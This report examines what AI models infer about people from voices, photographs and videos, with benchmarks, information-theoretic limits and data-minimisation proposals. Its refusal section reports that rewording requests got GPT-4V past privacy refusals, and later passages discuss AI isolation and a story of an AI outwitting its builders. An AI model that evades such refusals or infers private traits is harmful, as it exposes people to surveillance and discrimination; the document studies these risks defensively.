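Voices are easier to compare when everyone does the same task, such as reading a set passage, because a slow reader then stands out. In conversation, someone may speak slowly because the subject is difficult or the listener is a child. A quiet voice may be a sign of depression, or the microphone may be far away, or the speaker may be trying not to wake a baby. People also interrupt each other, so software has to identify who is speaking before it can measure anyone's voice.

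The few direct comparisons suggest that the speaking task can matter a great deal. In one study, people's descriptions of a picture predicted how lonely they were, but the stories they told freely did not. Another found that the content of a reading passage changed the speakers' pitch, which makes pitch harder to interpret as a sign of mood. However, a third study found that slower and quieter speech went with more severe depression in several countries and languages. That makes speaking rate and loudness better candidates than most measures for use outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show that they work in conversation.

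Only two of the 68 studies tested their results on a second set of people recorded elsewhere. Another 60 repeatedly split a single collection into training and test recordings, so both shared the same equipment, setting and type of participant. Half the studies had about 100 participants or fewer. Uy and colleagues conclude that existing research does not establish whether these measures remain valid in spontaneous or overheard speech.

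The research on heart failure has the same weakness, with one encouraging exception. Two of the highest accuracies for detecting the condition, 92% and 95%, came from comparisons of only 142 and 45 people. In the smaller comparison, the patients were also seven years older on average than the healthy volunteers. The exception used ordinary calls between nurses and 2,267 patients already known to have heart failure. From at least 20 seconds of a call, a model ranked patients by their risk of dying within a year with an AUC of 0.67. Fuller and colleagues consider this performance similar to that of the risk models doctors use now.

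Over an average follow-up of 20 months, 23% of the patients in the lowest-risk quarter died, compared with 54% in the highest. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and several medical measurements, so the voice probably carried information that those did not. A phone call made for another purpose can therefore reveal something about a patient's health. Everyone in the study had already been diagnosed with heart failure, so the result doesn't show that software could detect the condition in a stranger from a call.

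Knowing what a person normally sounds like also helps. In one small study of depression in the mental-health review, models trained on a patient's own earlier recordings could track changes in the severity of that patient's symptoms, but they did little better than chance on people whose recordings were not in the training data. A device that records one person for months may therefore reveal more about their mood than a single recording of a stranger. Two of the three passive studies followed people with bipolar disorder through their everyday phone calls. One of these, which followed participants for an average of 208 days, found links between the sound of the voice and mania that differed between men and women.

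Clues to a person's state can also appear in someone else's voice. In a study of phone calls between clinicians and patients with bipolar disorder, the clinicians spoke differently depending on the patient's mood. A recording of the clinician alone might therefore reveal something about the patient's mood.

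## What general-purpose AI models infer from ordinary recordings

A specialist system is trained for one kind of task. A gait system returns a name, a Parkinson's model returns a risk score, and neither can do the other's task without retraining on new labelled recordings. A multimodal model is a general-purpose AI model that takes in sound, images or video as well as text. A user can give it a photograph of a kitchen and ask where the owner lives, then give it a voicemail and ask how old the caller sounds, without training it for either task.

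Such a model also has wide background knowledge. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes one kind of specialist software for locating photographs, which turns a picture into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match among stored places. A multimodal model can instead read a shop sign, recognise the language and link it to places where people speak it. He, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out that the latest audio models process speech directly instead of using a transcript, which preserves details such as intonation and the presence of several speakers.

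The third change is that one model can combine clues of different kinds. Suppose a video comes from a country of 60 million people. One person in 20 has the speaker's accent, one in 300 lives in the town named on a street sign, and one in 200 does the job the speaker mentions. If the clues are independent, 60,000,000 ÷ (20 × 300 × 200), or 50 people, fit all three. But if everyone in the town has that accent, the accent doesn't narrow the search further, and 1,000 people fit. Treating related clues as independent can therefore make an identification look much more certain than it is.

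A few rough traits can still greatly narrow down who a speaker might be. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) used specialist software to infer gender, age, accent and profession from several recordings of each speaker. In that collection, 38.9% of speakers had a unique combination of true traits, and 31.9% had a unique combination of inferred traits. The second figure is not the share of speakers who could be correctly identified, because a unique combination of inferred traits can be wrong. It would also fall in a larger collection.

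### Personal details in photographs without people

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, 2024) tested what these models could infer about people who post pictures online. They collected photographs from Reddit, a discussion site where most users go by pseudonyms, and favoured pictures with nobody in them. In one example, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, recognised a football team's logo on a dormitory wall and inferred that the occupant was probably from Wisconsin.

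To find the right answers, the researchers studied each picture themselves, with no limit on time or web searches, and noted what they could work out about the person who posted it. They then read that person's last 100 comments and dropped any answer the comments contradicted. This left 554 answers covering eight attributes.

GPT-4V got 77.6% of the personal attributes right, and the best of five open-source models got 66.4%. GPT-4V did best on sex (94.5%) and place of residence (87.0%) and worst on income (46.3%). The residence figure includes answers that got only the country right, and it fell to 58.4% when the researchers required the correct state or city wherever they had been able to find one themselves. Letting the model enlarge parts of the picture raised that stricter figure by 6.5 points. Accuracy across all attributes was still 76.4% on pictures that showed no part of a person.

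These scores apply only to pictures in which a careful person had already found something to infer. Many photographs of kitchens contain no clue to the owner's income, and the test does not measure how often a model would invent one. It also could not show a model doing better than people, because it scored models against the researchers' own inferences.

The clearest differences between the model and the researchers were in time and cost. Labelling the pictures took the researchers about 40 hours, worth about $1,400 at their institution's rates. GPT-4V processed the whole set in five minutes for $12. The tedium of this work used to give some protection to people who posted ordinary photographs, and such models largely remove that protection.

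Later studies looked at collections of pictures. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) combined clues from several photographs of the same person to infer things such as health conditions and psychological traits. It found that comparing the photographs, as well as examining each one, improved accuracy. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites this kind of work as evidence that privacy risks build up across images.

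### Working out where a photograph was taken

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are well suited to locating photographs because one clue can narrow the search for the next. In *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the most advanced models placed up to 49% of street-level images within one kilometre of the correct location. A circle with that radius covers about 3 of the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land, so a correct answer would supply about 25 bits of information if all land were equally likely beforehand. The real figure is lower because people take far more photographs in cities than in deserts.

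*GeoExplain* (2025) found that no model available at the time matched human accuracy in locating scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street view is. Models have improved since June 2025, so this result is a poor guide to how they would compare with people now.

Captions can matter more than the choice of model when locating an image. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models on images from South Korea, first alone and then with captions. All the models performed poorly on the images alone. Vague captions gave mixed results, perhaps because a phrase such as "a convenience store near a subway" led the models to match the wrong details. With explicit clues in the captions, the best models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini, placed more than 45% of the images within a kilometre of their true location, and weaker models improved even more. A spoken remark in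 a video might help in the same way, though the study tested only written text.

By October 2026, using a general-purpose AI model to estimate where a photograph was taken could cost less than 20 cents. *Not Where You Think* (2026), which is mainly about protecting photographs from this kind of inference, tested GeoTrace, a system that has a model pick out clues and narrow the location from a broad region to a street. With GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, GeoTrace was more accurate at street level than an earlier specialised method and the same model answering directly, with or without web searches. At broader levels, such as identifying the right region, it was competitive but not clearly ahead. It cost about 12 cents a picture with GPT-5-mini and 17 cents with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, so a set of about 550 pictures cost less than $100 with either.

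### Traits in the sound of a voice

The broadest test of voices is *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It tested 13 audio models on eight speaker traits, using 22,064 audio clips, most of them from public lectures. The correct answers came from speakers' official biographies and public records, or from existing datasets for traits that change over time, such as weight. The table gives the highest score for each trait, the average score of the nine models the study classes as open-source, and how often the audio version of GPT-4o refused to answer. A refusal counts as a wrong answer.

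| Trait | Best score | Open-source average | GPT-4o refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96.4% | 92.9% | 63.4% |
| Income | 61.2% | 25.9% | 94.2% |
| Education | 58.3% | 14.5% | 65.0% |
| Accent | 54.1% | 25.9% | 54.4% |
| Age | 50.3% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Health | 49.6% | 42.9% | 20.2% |
| Social class | 47.2% | 26.6% | 49.3% |
| Weight | 43.8% | 25.0% | 100% |

Only gender was consistently easy to infer. The best scores for the other traits came from different models, so together they overstate what any single model could do. For example, Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the best scores for income and education but scored only 8.0% for social class.

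The high score for income needs particular caution. Wang and colleagues also asked the questions with empty audio to see how much the models relied on guesswork. Some weaker models, including MERaLION, gave almost the same spread of answers with or without a voice recording. Yet MERaLION scored 51.7% for income, second only to Qwen3-Omni-Flash's 61.2%, so a model can get about half the income questions right while hardly using the recording. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's answers did change with the audio, so it probably drew some information from the voices, but the recordings may have added closer to 10 points than 60 to its score.

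The health scores look even weaker. Ten of the 13 models scored between 43% and 50%, and the other three refused more often than any of those ten. Such similar scores from different models suggest that many gave nearly everyone the same answer. Even accurate answers to a broad question about health status would fall far short of diagnosing Parkinson's disease or diabetes.

HearSay also tested whether the models were using the voice or the words. With only transcripts, even the best scores were below random guessing, which is good evidence that the models had used the sound. But guessing should score about as well as chance, so the models probably declined to answer many questions when they had only transcripts, and the comparison may underestimate what the words reveal.

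Some models did better when asked to reason before answering, and others did worse. Qwen3-Omni-Flash improved by 22.1 points on accent, from about 6% to 28%, and by 10.8 points on income. Kimi-Audio lost 13.7 points on income, and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 23.5 points on weight. The study's main claim that reasoning increases the risk therefore holds for only some of the models.

Models score much higher when they can also use what the speaker says. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) paired an audio model with a second model that reasoned about the first one's output. Different pairs inferred 12 attributes, including occupation and marital status, with average accuracies of 81% to 83%. These pairs all used the same audio model, but accuracy on accent ranged from 51.6% to 69.1% depending on the reasoning model. Some of the test clips came from television dramas, whose characters often reveal a lot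 about themselves in a few lines. Accuracy on health was 96% to 97%, which may mean little if most of the characters were healthy.

Age and accent are also harder to infer than gender for specialist software, although it was tested on different recordings. The classifiers in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* scored 0.99 for gender when they had several recordings of each speaker. For age they scored 0.83 to 0.85, but random guessing weighted by how common each age group was would have scored 0.71.

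### Where only specialist systems have been tested here

General models have inferred personal details from photographs, locations from street scenes, and gender and some other traits from voices. In lie detection, GPT-4o did about as well as specialist software tested on an unfamiliar dataset.

In several other tasks, a general-purpose model did part of the work inside a specialist system. Language models corrected text recovered from keyboard sounds after other software had found the clicks and grouped them. A general-purpose vision model improved the FarSight system's recognition of people by their gait.

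The results for PINs, micro-expressions, pulse, encryption keys and the diagnosis of particular illnesses came from specialist methods, so they do not show whether a multimodal model could make the same inferences from the same recordings.

### How developers limit what a model will state

Developers mostly limit these inferences by training the finished model to refuse certain requests or answer them cautiously. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a public account of the model's safety testing, treats identifying speakers and attributing traits to them as separate risks.

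Speaker identification means naming someone from their voice, which could help with surveillance. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker unless the content of the recording identified them. The model was still allowed to name the source of a famous quotation, such as Abraham Lincoln for "four score and seven years ago", whoever was speaking. The deployed model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83% in an early version. It complied with 83% of those it should have answered, up from 70%.

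OpenAI divided traits into two groups. "Ungrounded inference" covers traits that nobody could determine from the audio alone, such as intelligence, religion, occupation and criminal history. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse to infer these. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that a voice could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. For these, GPT-4o was supposed to hedge, for example by saying that someone sounds as if they have a British accent. It behaved correctly in 84% of tests, up from 60%.

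The two groups of inferences carry different risks. A guess about a speaker's intelligence is likely to be wrong and may repeat a prejudice, while a guess about nationality may be right and expose someone who wanted to hide it. New evidence can change which group a trait belongs in. OpenAI classed socioeconomic status as an ungrounded inference, but if models can infer even a little about income from a voice, privacy is a reason to refuse as well as the risk of error.

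OpenAI (2025) reports that o3 and o4-mini refused every ordinary request to identify a person in a photograph. When testers tried to defeat the refusals, o3 still refused 95% of the time and o4-mini 88%, compared with 77% for the older o1. On ungrounded inferences, such as which of two people looks more dangerous, o3 scored 99% on ordinary requests and 92% on adversarial ones. Neither test covered identifying where a photograph was taken, which o3 could often do with the help of a caption.

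More recent cards report results for different categories:

- **Voice:** OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for the voice models that OpenAI released in July, lists speaker identification and sensitive traits among the subjects that testers examined, but gives no separate score for either. It does score the handling of personal data. The main model behaved safely in 96% of difficult cases drawn from real use, the same as its predecessor, and in 97% of artificial ones, up from 90%. OpenAI also checks conversations as they happen and can interrupt an unsafe answer.
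- **Images:** The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use disallowed requests that combine text and pictures. Astra generally did better than the previous model.
- **Surveillance:** Anthropic tests how its models respond over several turns to requests for help with tracking and surveillance. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's overall performance was comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

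A high score for handling personal data does not show how often a model would guess a caller's age or name a stranger, so these results can't replace the separate scores that OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025.

Companies that build products on a model can give it a standing instruction not to infer personal attributes. Wang and colleagues tested this on six models in HearSay. The average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income and from 5% to 58% for education, but only from 0.1% to 14% for accent, and it stayed below 1% for gender. The models may not have treated gender as private, since people usually notice it as soon as someone speaks.

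### Why a refusal doesn't remove the information

A model that declines to state a trait may still have information about it, because refusal affects the end of the process. An audio model first converts the recording and the user's question into lists of numbers and joins them:

Z = [φₐ(xₐ) ∥ φₜ(xₜ)]

xₐ is the audio, xₜ is the text of the question, φₐ and φₜ are the parts of the model that convert each into a list, and the double bar joins the two lists end to end. The model then produces its reply piece by piece, using Z and whatever it has written so far. Any trace of the speaker's age in Z is there whether the model replies "she sounds about sixty" or "I can't help with that."

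The most direct evidence comes from Tömekçe and colleagues' tests of GPT-4V on photographs. When they asked directly for personal details, the model refused 54.5% of the time and answered correctly only 20.6% of the time. When they reworded the request but kept the same pictures, it refused 1.2% of the time and was right 76.0% of the time, so the first score understated what the model could infer. The drop in counted refusals explains only part of the improvement. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer also rose, from about 45% to 77%, perhaps because the new wording produced fewer vague replies.

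GPT-4o's results in HearSay support the same conclusion. It named the right gender in only 4.3% of clips and refused in 63.4%. In the other 36.6%, guessing would have been right about half the time, but GPT-4o was right only about one time in nine, so it probably avoided the question in ways that the count of refusals missed. On education, it answered 35% of the questions and was right about 59% of the time, almost the same rate as Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which answered nearly all of them. GPT-4o may have answered the easier questions, but its overall score of 20.7% clearly understates what it could infer.

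A refusal doesn't prove that a model has the answer. GPT-4o refused every question about weight, so it would have scored zero however well it could estimate weight. A better test is to examine the numbers inside the model, as Maurya and colleagues did with their keystroke models. If a second model could recover a speaker's age from the numbers inside an audio model that refuses to state it, that would show the audio model had the information.

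Information that a model does not reveal can still affect what it does. In experiments by He and colleagues, models that processed speech directly created risks of biased decisions, speaker identification and emotion detection that systems working from transcripts did not create in the same way. A model that assesses recorded job interviews could refuse to name a candidate's accent and still give the candidate a lower mark because of it. Training the model to refuse questions about accents would not prevent this, but withholding the sound of the voice would.

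## How much a recording can reveal to a better analyst

The experiments so far measured what particular programs got out of particular recordings. A more capable system might get more out of the same recordings, so the published scores don't set an upper limit. They are closer to a lower limit, provided that a confounder or an easy test did not inflate them. The upper limit is the amount of information in the recording, which we can define using information theory.

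### No analysis adds information

Let X be a secret, such as a PIN, and Y a recording of someone typing it. The mutual information between them, I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which the recording reduces uncertainty about the secret, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the secret before analyzing the recording, which is 13.3 bits for a random four-digit PIN. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left after an ideal analysis. If the recording is unrelated to the secret, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero.

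Now let Z be whatever an analyst produces from the recording, such as a guess or a ranked list. The chain X → Y → Z means that the analyst's output depends on the secret only through the recording. In that case:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

No analysis can yield more information about a secret than the recording contains. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) presents this standard result, called the data-processing inequality. Software can sharpen a blurred video and make a finger easier to see, but it can only guess at any detail the camera missed.

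Background data from outside the recording can raise the limit. For example, an analyst who knows the cardholder's date of birth can try it as a PIN. If W is the background data, the limit becomes I(X;Y,W), the information about the secret in the recording and the background data together. Training a program on labelled recordings of other people helps it learn how secrets affect recordings. This doesn't raise the limit, because the original limit is already defined for an ideal analyst who knows that relationship perfectly.

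### From bits to guesses

Fano's inequality converts bits into a limit on successful guesses. For a secret with M equally likely values:

chance that one guess is right ≤ (I(X;Y) + 1) ÷ log₂ M

Suppose a video carries 5 bits of information about a random four-digit PIN. Over many such videos, even the most capable program can get at most (5 + 1) ÷ 13.29, or about 45%, of the PINs right with one guess each.

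The video leaves 13.29 − 5 = 8.29 bits of uncertainty about the PIN. Learning whether the program's guess is right resolves at most 1 bit. If the guess is wrong, finding the true PIN among the other 9,999 takes at most about 13.29 more bits. So 8.29 can't be more than 1 + 13.29 × the chance of error, and the chance of error must be at least 55%. For three guesses, a version of the bound replaces M, the number of possible PINs, with M ÷ 3, which raises the limit on success to about 51%.

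Fano's inequality gives a limit that even the best analyst can't pass, but it doesn't predict how well an actual attack will do, as *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) points out. Five bits can take very different forms:

- The video always suggests one PIN, which is right 45% of the time, and gives no clue to the others. One guess succeeds 45% of the time.
- The video shows the whole PIN clearly 38% of the time and is otherwise useless. One guess succeeds 38% of the time.
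- The video always narrows the PIN to about 312 equally likely candidates. One guess succeeds 0.3% of the time.

An average number of bits is therefore a poor guide to what a thief with one guess can do. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (2023) proves that when all values of the secret are equally likely, another measure, called max-information, exactly determines the success rate of a single guess. Each bit of max-information doubles the chance of success. By that measure, the three videos carry about 12, 12 and 5 bits.

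A successful attack also sets a minimum on how much information a recording contains. Cardaioli and colleagues' model found 41% of four-digit PINs within three guesses, so the videos must have carried at least 3.8 bits about the PIN on average. A better model could raise that minimum, but a later model's failure could not lower it. The figure comes from a test with only six people, so it may not hold for others.

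### Why nobody knows the true number of bits

To calculate the mutual information exactly, researchers would have to know how likely each possible recording is given each possible secret. One second of ordinary digital audio consists of tens of thousands of numbers, so there are too many possible recordings to do this, and researchers can only estimate the mutual information from samples.

McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that it is impractical to show from samples that two variables, such as a recording and a secret, share a large amount of information, unless researchers make assumptions about the data. If a method uses N samples to calculate a minimum for the mutual information with 99% confidence, that minimum will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Guaranteeing 100 bits would take roughly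 90 trillion samples. This limit matters for a page of typing or a long conversation, but not for a four-digit PIN, which holds only 13.3 bits.

The upper limit on what a video can reveal about a PIN is hard to establish. If a program recovers the PIN, the video must have contained the information. But to prove that the video holds no more than 5 bits about the PIN, researchers would have to rule out every better program, including those nobody has written yet.

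Estimates without guarantees can still be useful, but it is hard to know when to trust them. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, using artificial data and real images paired so that they knew the true mutual information. No method was best everywhere, and the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the mutual information. Abdelaleem (2025) is more optimistic in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* about cases where a few hidden factors account for the whole connection, and got reliable estimates in artificial tests with as few as 256 samples. The sound of a single key might be such a case, but it seems less likely that the connection between a voice and an illness is that simple.

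The classical theory assumes that the analyst has unlimited computing power. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message may hold enough information to recover the text but lack the computing power to do so. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore counts only the information that an analyst with limited computing power can use. Decrypting the message increases this usable information, and the paper concludes that computation can violate the data-processing inequality. The inequality still holds for the total information, which decryption does not increase.

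In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about learning. Their examples include AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at board games by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules are short, but AlphaZero used a great deal of computation to turn them into skill. Similarly, a system that uses far more computation on an old recording might find patterns that earlier programs missed. The data-processing inequality limits what it can find, but is no reason to think today's programs are close to that limit.

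### Weak decoders, faint signals and missing links

Some inferences fail because the decoder is too weak to find information that is in the recording. The older keyboard decoders failed this way, since Okada and colleagues' program recovered readable text from the same sounds. A better analyst can solve this problem completely.

Other inferences fail because the recording contains too little signal. Parkinson's disease seems to affect the voice, but in the Bridge2AI audit the speech model's score was only moderate after Purkayastha removed most of the help it got from age and country. A better model might raise that score somewhat, but beyond some unknown point only a longer or clearer recording would help.

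Some signals that supposedly reveal a fact are unrelated to it, and a better analyst or camera can't change that. The available evidence suggests that truthful people show micro-expressions about as often as liars do, so even a perfect detector of micro-expressions would be useless for detecting lies. Other parts of the same video might still carry some information about lying.

All three failures produce the same low score, so the score alone doesn't reveal the cause. If a new decoder succeeds on the same recordings, the old one was weak. If the old decoder succeeds on longer or cleaner recordings, the original signal was too faint for it. The best test for a missing link is to count how often the sign appears in people for whom the fact is true and in people for whom it is false, which requires no decoder. Without such a count, a developer may mistake a missing link for a weak decoder and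 keep building more powerful lie detectors around a sign that isn't linked to lying.

### How weak clues add up

A clue too weak to settle anything may still matter in combination with others. The digital-rights group EFF explains how to measure a clue to someone's identity:

bits = −log₂ (share of people who fit the clue)

Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information (log₂ 8,000,000,000). In EFF's example, a birthday gives 8.5 bits, gender gives 1, and a Louisville, Kentucky, ZIP code with 452 residents gives 23.8. The total is 33.3 bits, which is probably enough to identify someone.

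The addition works only if the clues are independent. A star sign is worth 3.6 bits to someone who knows nothing else about a person, but nothing to someone who knows the birthday. EFF also gives a case in between. For someone born in December, learning that they are a Capricorn adds 1.6 bits. The general rule for two clues Y₁ and Y₂ is:

I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁)

The last term counts only what the second clue adds to the first, so overlapping clues reveal less together than the sum of what each reveals alone. In rarer cases, two clues together reveal more than that sum. For example, an encrypted message and its key together reveal the text, though each alone may reveal nothing about it.

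Even 33 independent bits may not identify someone, because 33 is an average and some people are less distinctive than others. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) calculated in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* that with an average of 40 bits, an analyst might correctly identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on how the clues vary between people.

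Their model predicts results in large groups from results in small ones. For example, a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 should identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. Most of the gait collections had test groups of 1,000 people or fewer, so scores could be much lower in a city.

Identification becomes less accurate as the group grows, but how much less depends on the trait. Rocher and colleagues predict that recognising people by their writing style becomes much less accurate in groups of more than 100 to 1,000. But they estimate that one face-recognition system could pick out the right person from a single photograph 62% of the time among all 7.53 billion people then alive. That estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from a test on a million faces, about 0.013% of the world's population. When the researchers checked their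 forecasts for comparable methods, using proportionally larger samples of 0.1%, the typical error was 23 percentage points.

Places and times are especially strong clues. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four known points, each a place and time, would single out 93% of people in a dataset covering 60 million. The minimum they could prove was only 22%, but it rose to 87% with five points. A few videos that reveal where and when someone filmed them might therefore be enough to identify that person, if the analyst also has a location dataset to compare them with. Even then, the match would be probable rather than certain. Hayes (2014), in *Uniquely Me!*, reports the argument that nobody can prove a combination of traits unique without a complete register of the population, which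 seldom exists.

Longer recordings help because they contain repeated clues to the same fact. If the clues are independent, the chance of error falls exponentially as their number grows, according to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*. A clue that gives the right answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question 60% of the time may carry as little as 0.03 bits of information. But an analyst who goes with the majority of 101 such independent clues will be right about 98% of the time.

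Combining clues, like averaging pixels, fails when the clues share their errors. A speaker's cold affects every sentence, so clips from different weeks would be more useful than one long clip from a single day. If someone types a PIN only once, another hour of video reveals nothing more about it unless they do something else that depends on it.

### The superintelligence and the falling apple

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considers how much an analyst far more intelligent than any human could infer from very little data. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one a second. After about six weeks they have delivered 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte. People spend decades studying this message and six more like it, and work out much of the physics of the senders' five-dimensional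 universe. They eventually outwit the aliens, who didn't realize how much the messages revealed. The humans in the story represent an AI system, and the aliens represent the people who built it.

Yudkowsky then claims, more boldly, that in our own world a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be only "a hypothesis", and perhaps not the leading one. He adds that the superintelligence might think of it from a single frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

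He accepts that there is a limit. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit unrelated to a fact reveals nothing about it. But he thinks people wrongly assume that the limit must be close to what human scientists achieve. He places it at Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones a higher prior, and updates them all by Bayes' rule. No one could build this method because it would need infinite computing power, so the limit is theoretical.

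In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that a few frames don't contain the necessary evidence. Two frames might be enough to infer that the apple is a solid object in three-dimensional space, if it has turned slightly between them. Three might suggest that it is accelerating. Further frames quickly become less informative, and the 2,001st frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing.

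The frames also don't show that masses attract each other, which is the central idea of Newton's theory. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. The essay's figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too small, but correcting it hardly matters, because each apple would still move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. That is several hundred times less than the vibrations that Davis and colleagues measured with a high-speed camera.

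Many other theories fit a falling apple equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Physicists needed purpose-built experiments to choose between them, such as Cavendish's measurement of the pull between heavy balls. They needed precise astronomy to choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's, including the measurement of a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

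One reply is that simplicity can favour a theory as well as evidence. General relativity looks complicated to people who learn Newton's theory first, but a superintelligence fluent in the geometry of curved space might find it about as simple. It would then give general relativity a reasonable prior probability before seeing the apple move. But the hypothesis also has to account for the picture, which requires describing a camera, a planet and an apple as well as a law of gravity. A theory with the wrong laws but a simpler account of the pixels might score higher.

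Bayes' rule shows how much of the dispute is about priors. With E for Einstein's theory and N for Newton's:

P(E|frames) ÷ P(N|frames) = (P(E) ÷ P(N)) × (P(frames|E) ÷ P(frames|N))

Both theories predict practically the same three frames, so the last term is almost exactly 1. The video therefore leaves the odds between the theories almost unchanged, however intelligently someone analyzes the frames.

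Yudkowsky can therefore be right that general relativity would be on the list, while titotal is right that the frames could not confirm it. In the essay, titotal mentions the weaker reading, in which the superintelligence only invents the equations, but sets it aside because titotal cares about whether the superintelligence could use the knowledge to achieve things. Instead, titotal argues against the stronger claim that the superintelligence would give both theories a fairly high probability. Yudkowsky's wording fits the weaker reading better, though "under direct consideration" implies more than a formula on an endless list.

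They also allow the analyst different amounts of prior knowledge. Yudkowsky gives it mathematics and a preference for simple laws, while titotal gives it only the frames, "with no other information". Einstein had far more than either of them allows, including centuries of astronomy and experiment. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a fairer trial of scientific creativity, in which an AI system would receive everything known before a historical breakthrough and nothing later, then try to make the discovery.

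An AI system that analyses recordings of people starts with even more knowledge, since its training can cover physics textbooks, millions of voices and medical research, including the finding that Parkinson's disease affects speech. The system can therefore easily form hypotheses about a caller, but the harm an unconfirmed hypothesis can do depends on how easily someone can check it. A thief with a stolen card and a shortlist of three PINs can check them at a cash machine in a minute. Confirming that a caller has Parkinson's disease takes a medical examination, and an employer who hears about the suspicion may act on it without waiting for the results.

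## Limiting the recordings an AI system receives

People can decide which recordings a future AI system gets, even though nobody knows how much it will be able to infer from them. An information channel is any route by which data reaches the system, such as a microphone, a camera or a transcript. For each channel, a designer can ask whether the task needs it and what else it would reveal.

A kitchen timer with a dial needs no audio, and one that people set by speaking needs only a few words, such as "ten minutes". A microphone that sends sound to an AI model all day would also record family arguments, the sound of typing and gradual changes in everyone's voice over the years.

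European data-protection law includes a principle called data minimisation, which means collecting only the personal data that a purpose requires. The principle is easy to apply to a form, because a company that doesn't need people's dates of birth can remove that field. It is harder to apply to recordings, because the side channels are mixed with the part the task needs.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that keeping an advanced AI system isolated would require limiting the information that enters it, including information about people, as well as the information that leaves it.

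### Forbidding inferences or withholding data

A developer can give an AI system the whole recording and forbid it to draw certain conclusions, for example by training it to refuse questions about a speaker's identity. The developer must then list the conclusions to forbid, and the list will have gaps. Before 2023, few developers would have thought to include encryption keys read from a card reader's power light. Apple kept the Vision Pro's raw eye-tracking data away from apps, but the eyes of the wearer's avatar revealed what the wearer typed.

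To withhold data, a designer needs a list of what the task requires. This list is usually short, and the designer has to work it out anyway. The system receives nothing else, so it also doesn't receive traces in the withheld data that nobody has discovered yet.

The data-processing inequality makes this precise. Let X be any secret, T the part of the recording that reaches the AI system, and Z whatever the system infers. If the system has no other source of information about X, then

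I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;T) ≤ H(T)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the AI system receives, T, before it arrives. Suppose a program watches a room in a care home and sends the AI system a yes or no once a minute to indicate whether someone has fallen. These messages carry at most 1,440 bits a day. If the program reports about one fall a month, they are so predictable that they carry at most about half a bit a day on average. This limit applies to all secrets combined, however capable the analyst.

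The same guarantee is too weak to help with richer data. Even when compressed as far as possible, a transcript of an hour's conversation would hold tens of thousands of bits, which is more than enough for a password or a diagnosis. The designer then has to consider what kinds of information remain in the transcript and what else the system can access. Withholding someone's voice does little to hide an illness if the system can also read a calendar full of hospital appointments.

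Forbidding an AI system from making certain inferences is still worthwhile when its task requires sensitive audio or video. A pronunciation coach has to hear the speaker's voice, so a rule against guessing the speaker's nationality may be one of the few protections available. But such a rule is weaker than withholding the recording, because the information can still affect what the system does.

### From no sensor to a transcript

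Leaving a sensor out of a device limits the recordings an AI system receives more than any other measure. A doorbell with no microphone can't record a conversation on the pavement, whatever software its maker installs later. Switching a microphone off in software protects less reliably, because an update or a mistake can switch it on again. A device without the sensor loses every feature that needs it, and a visitor's phone can still record.

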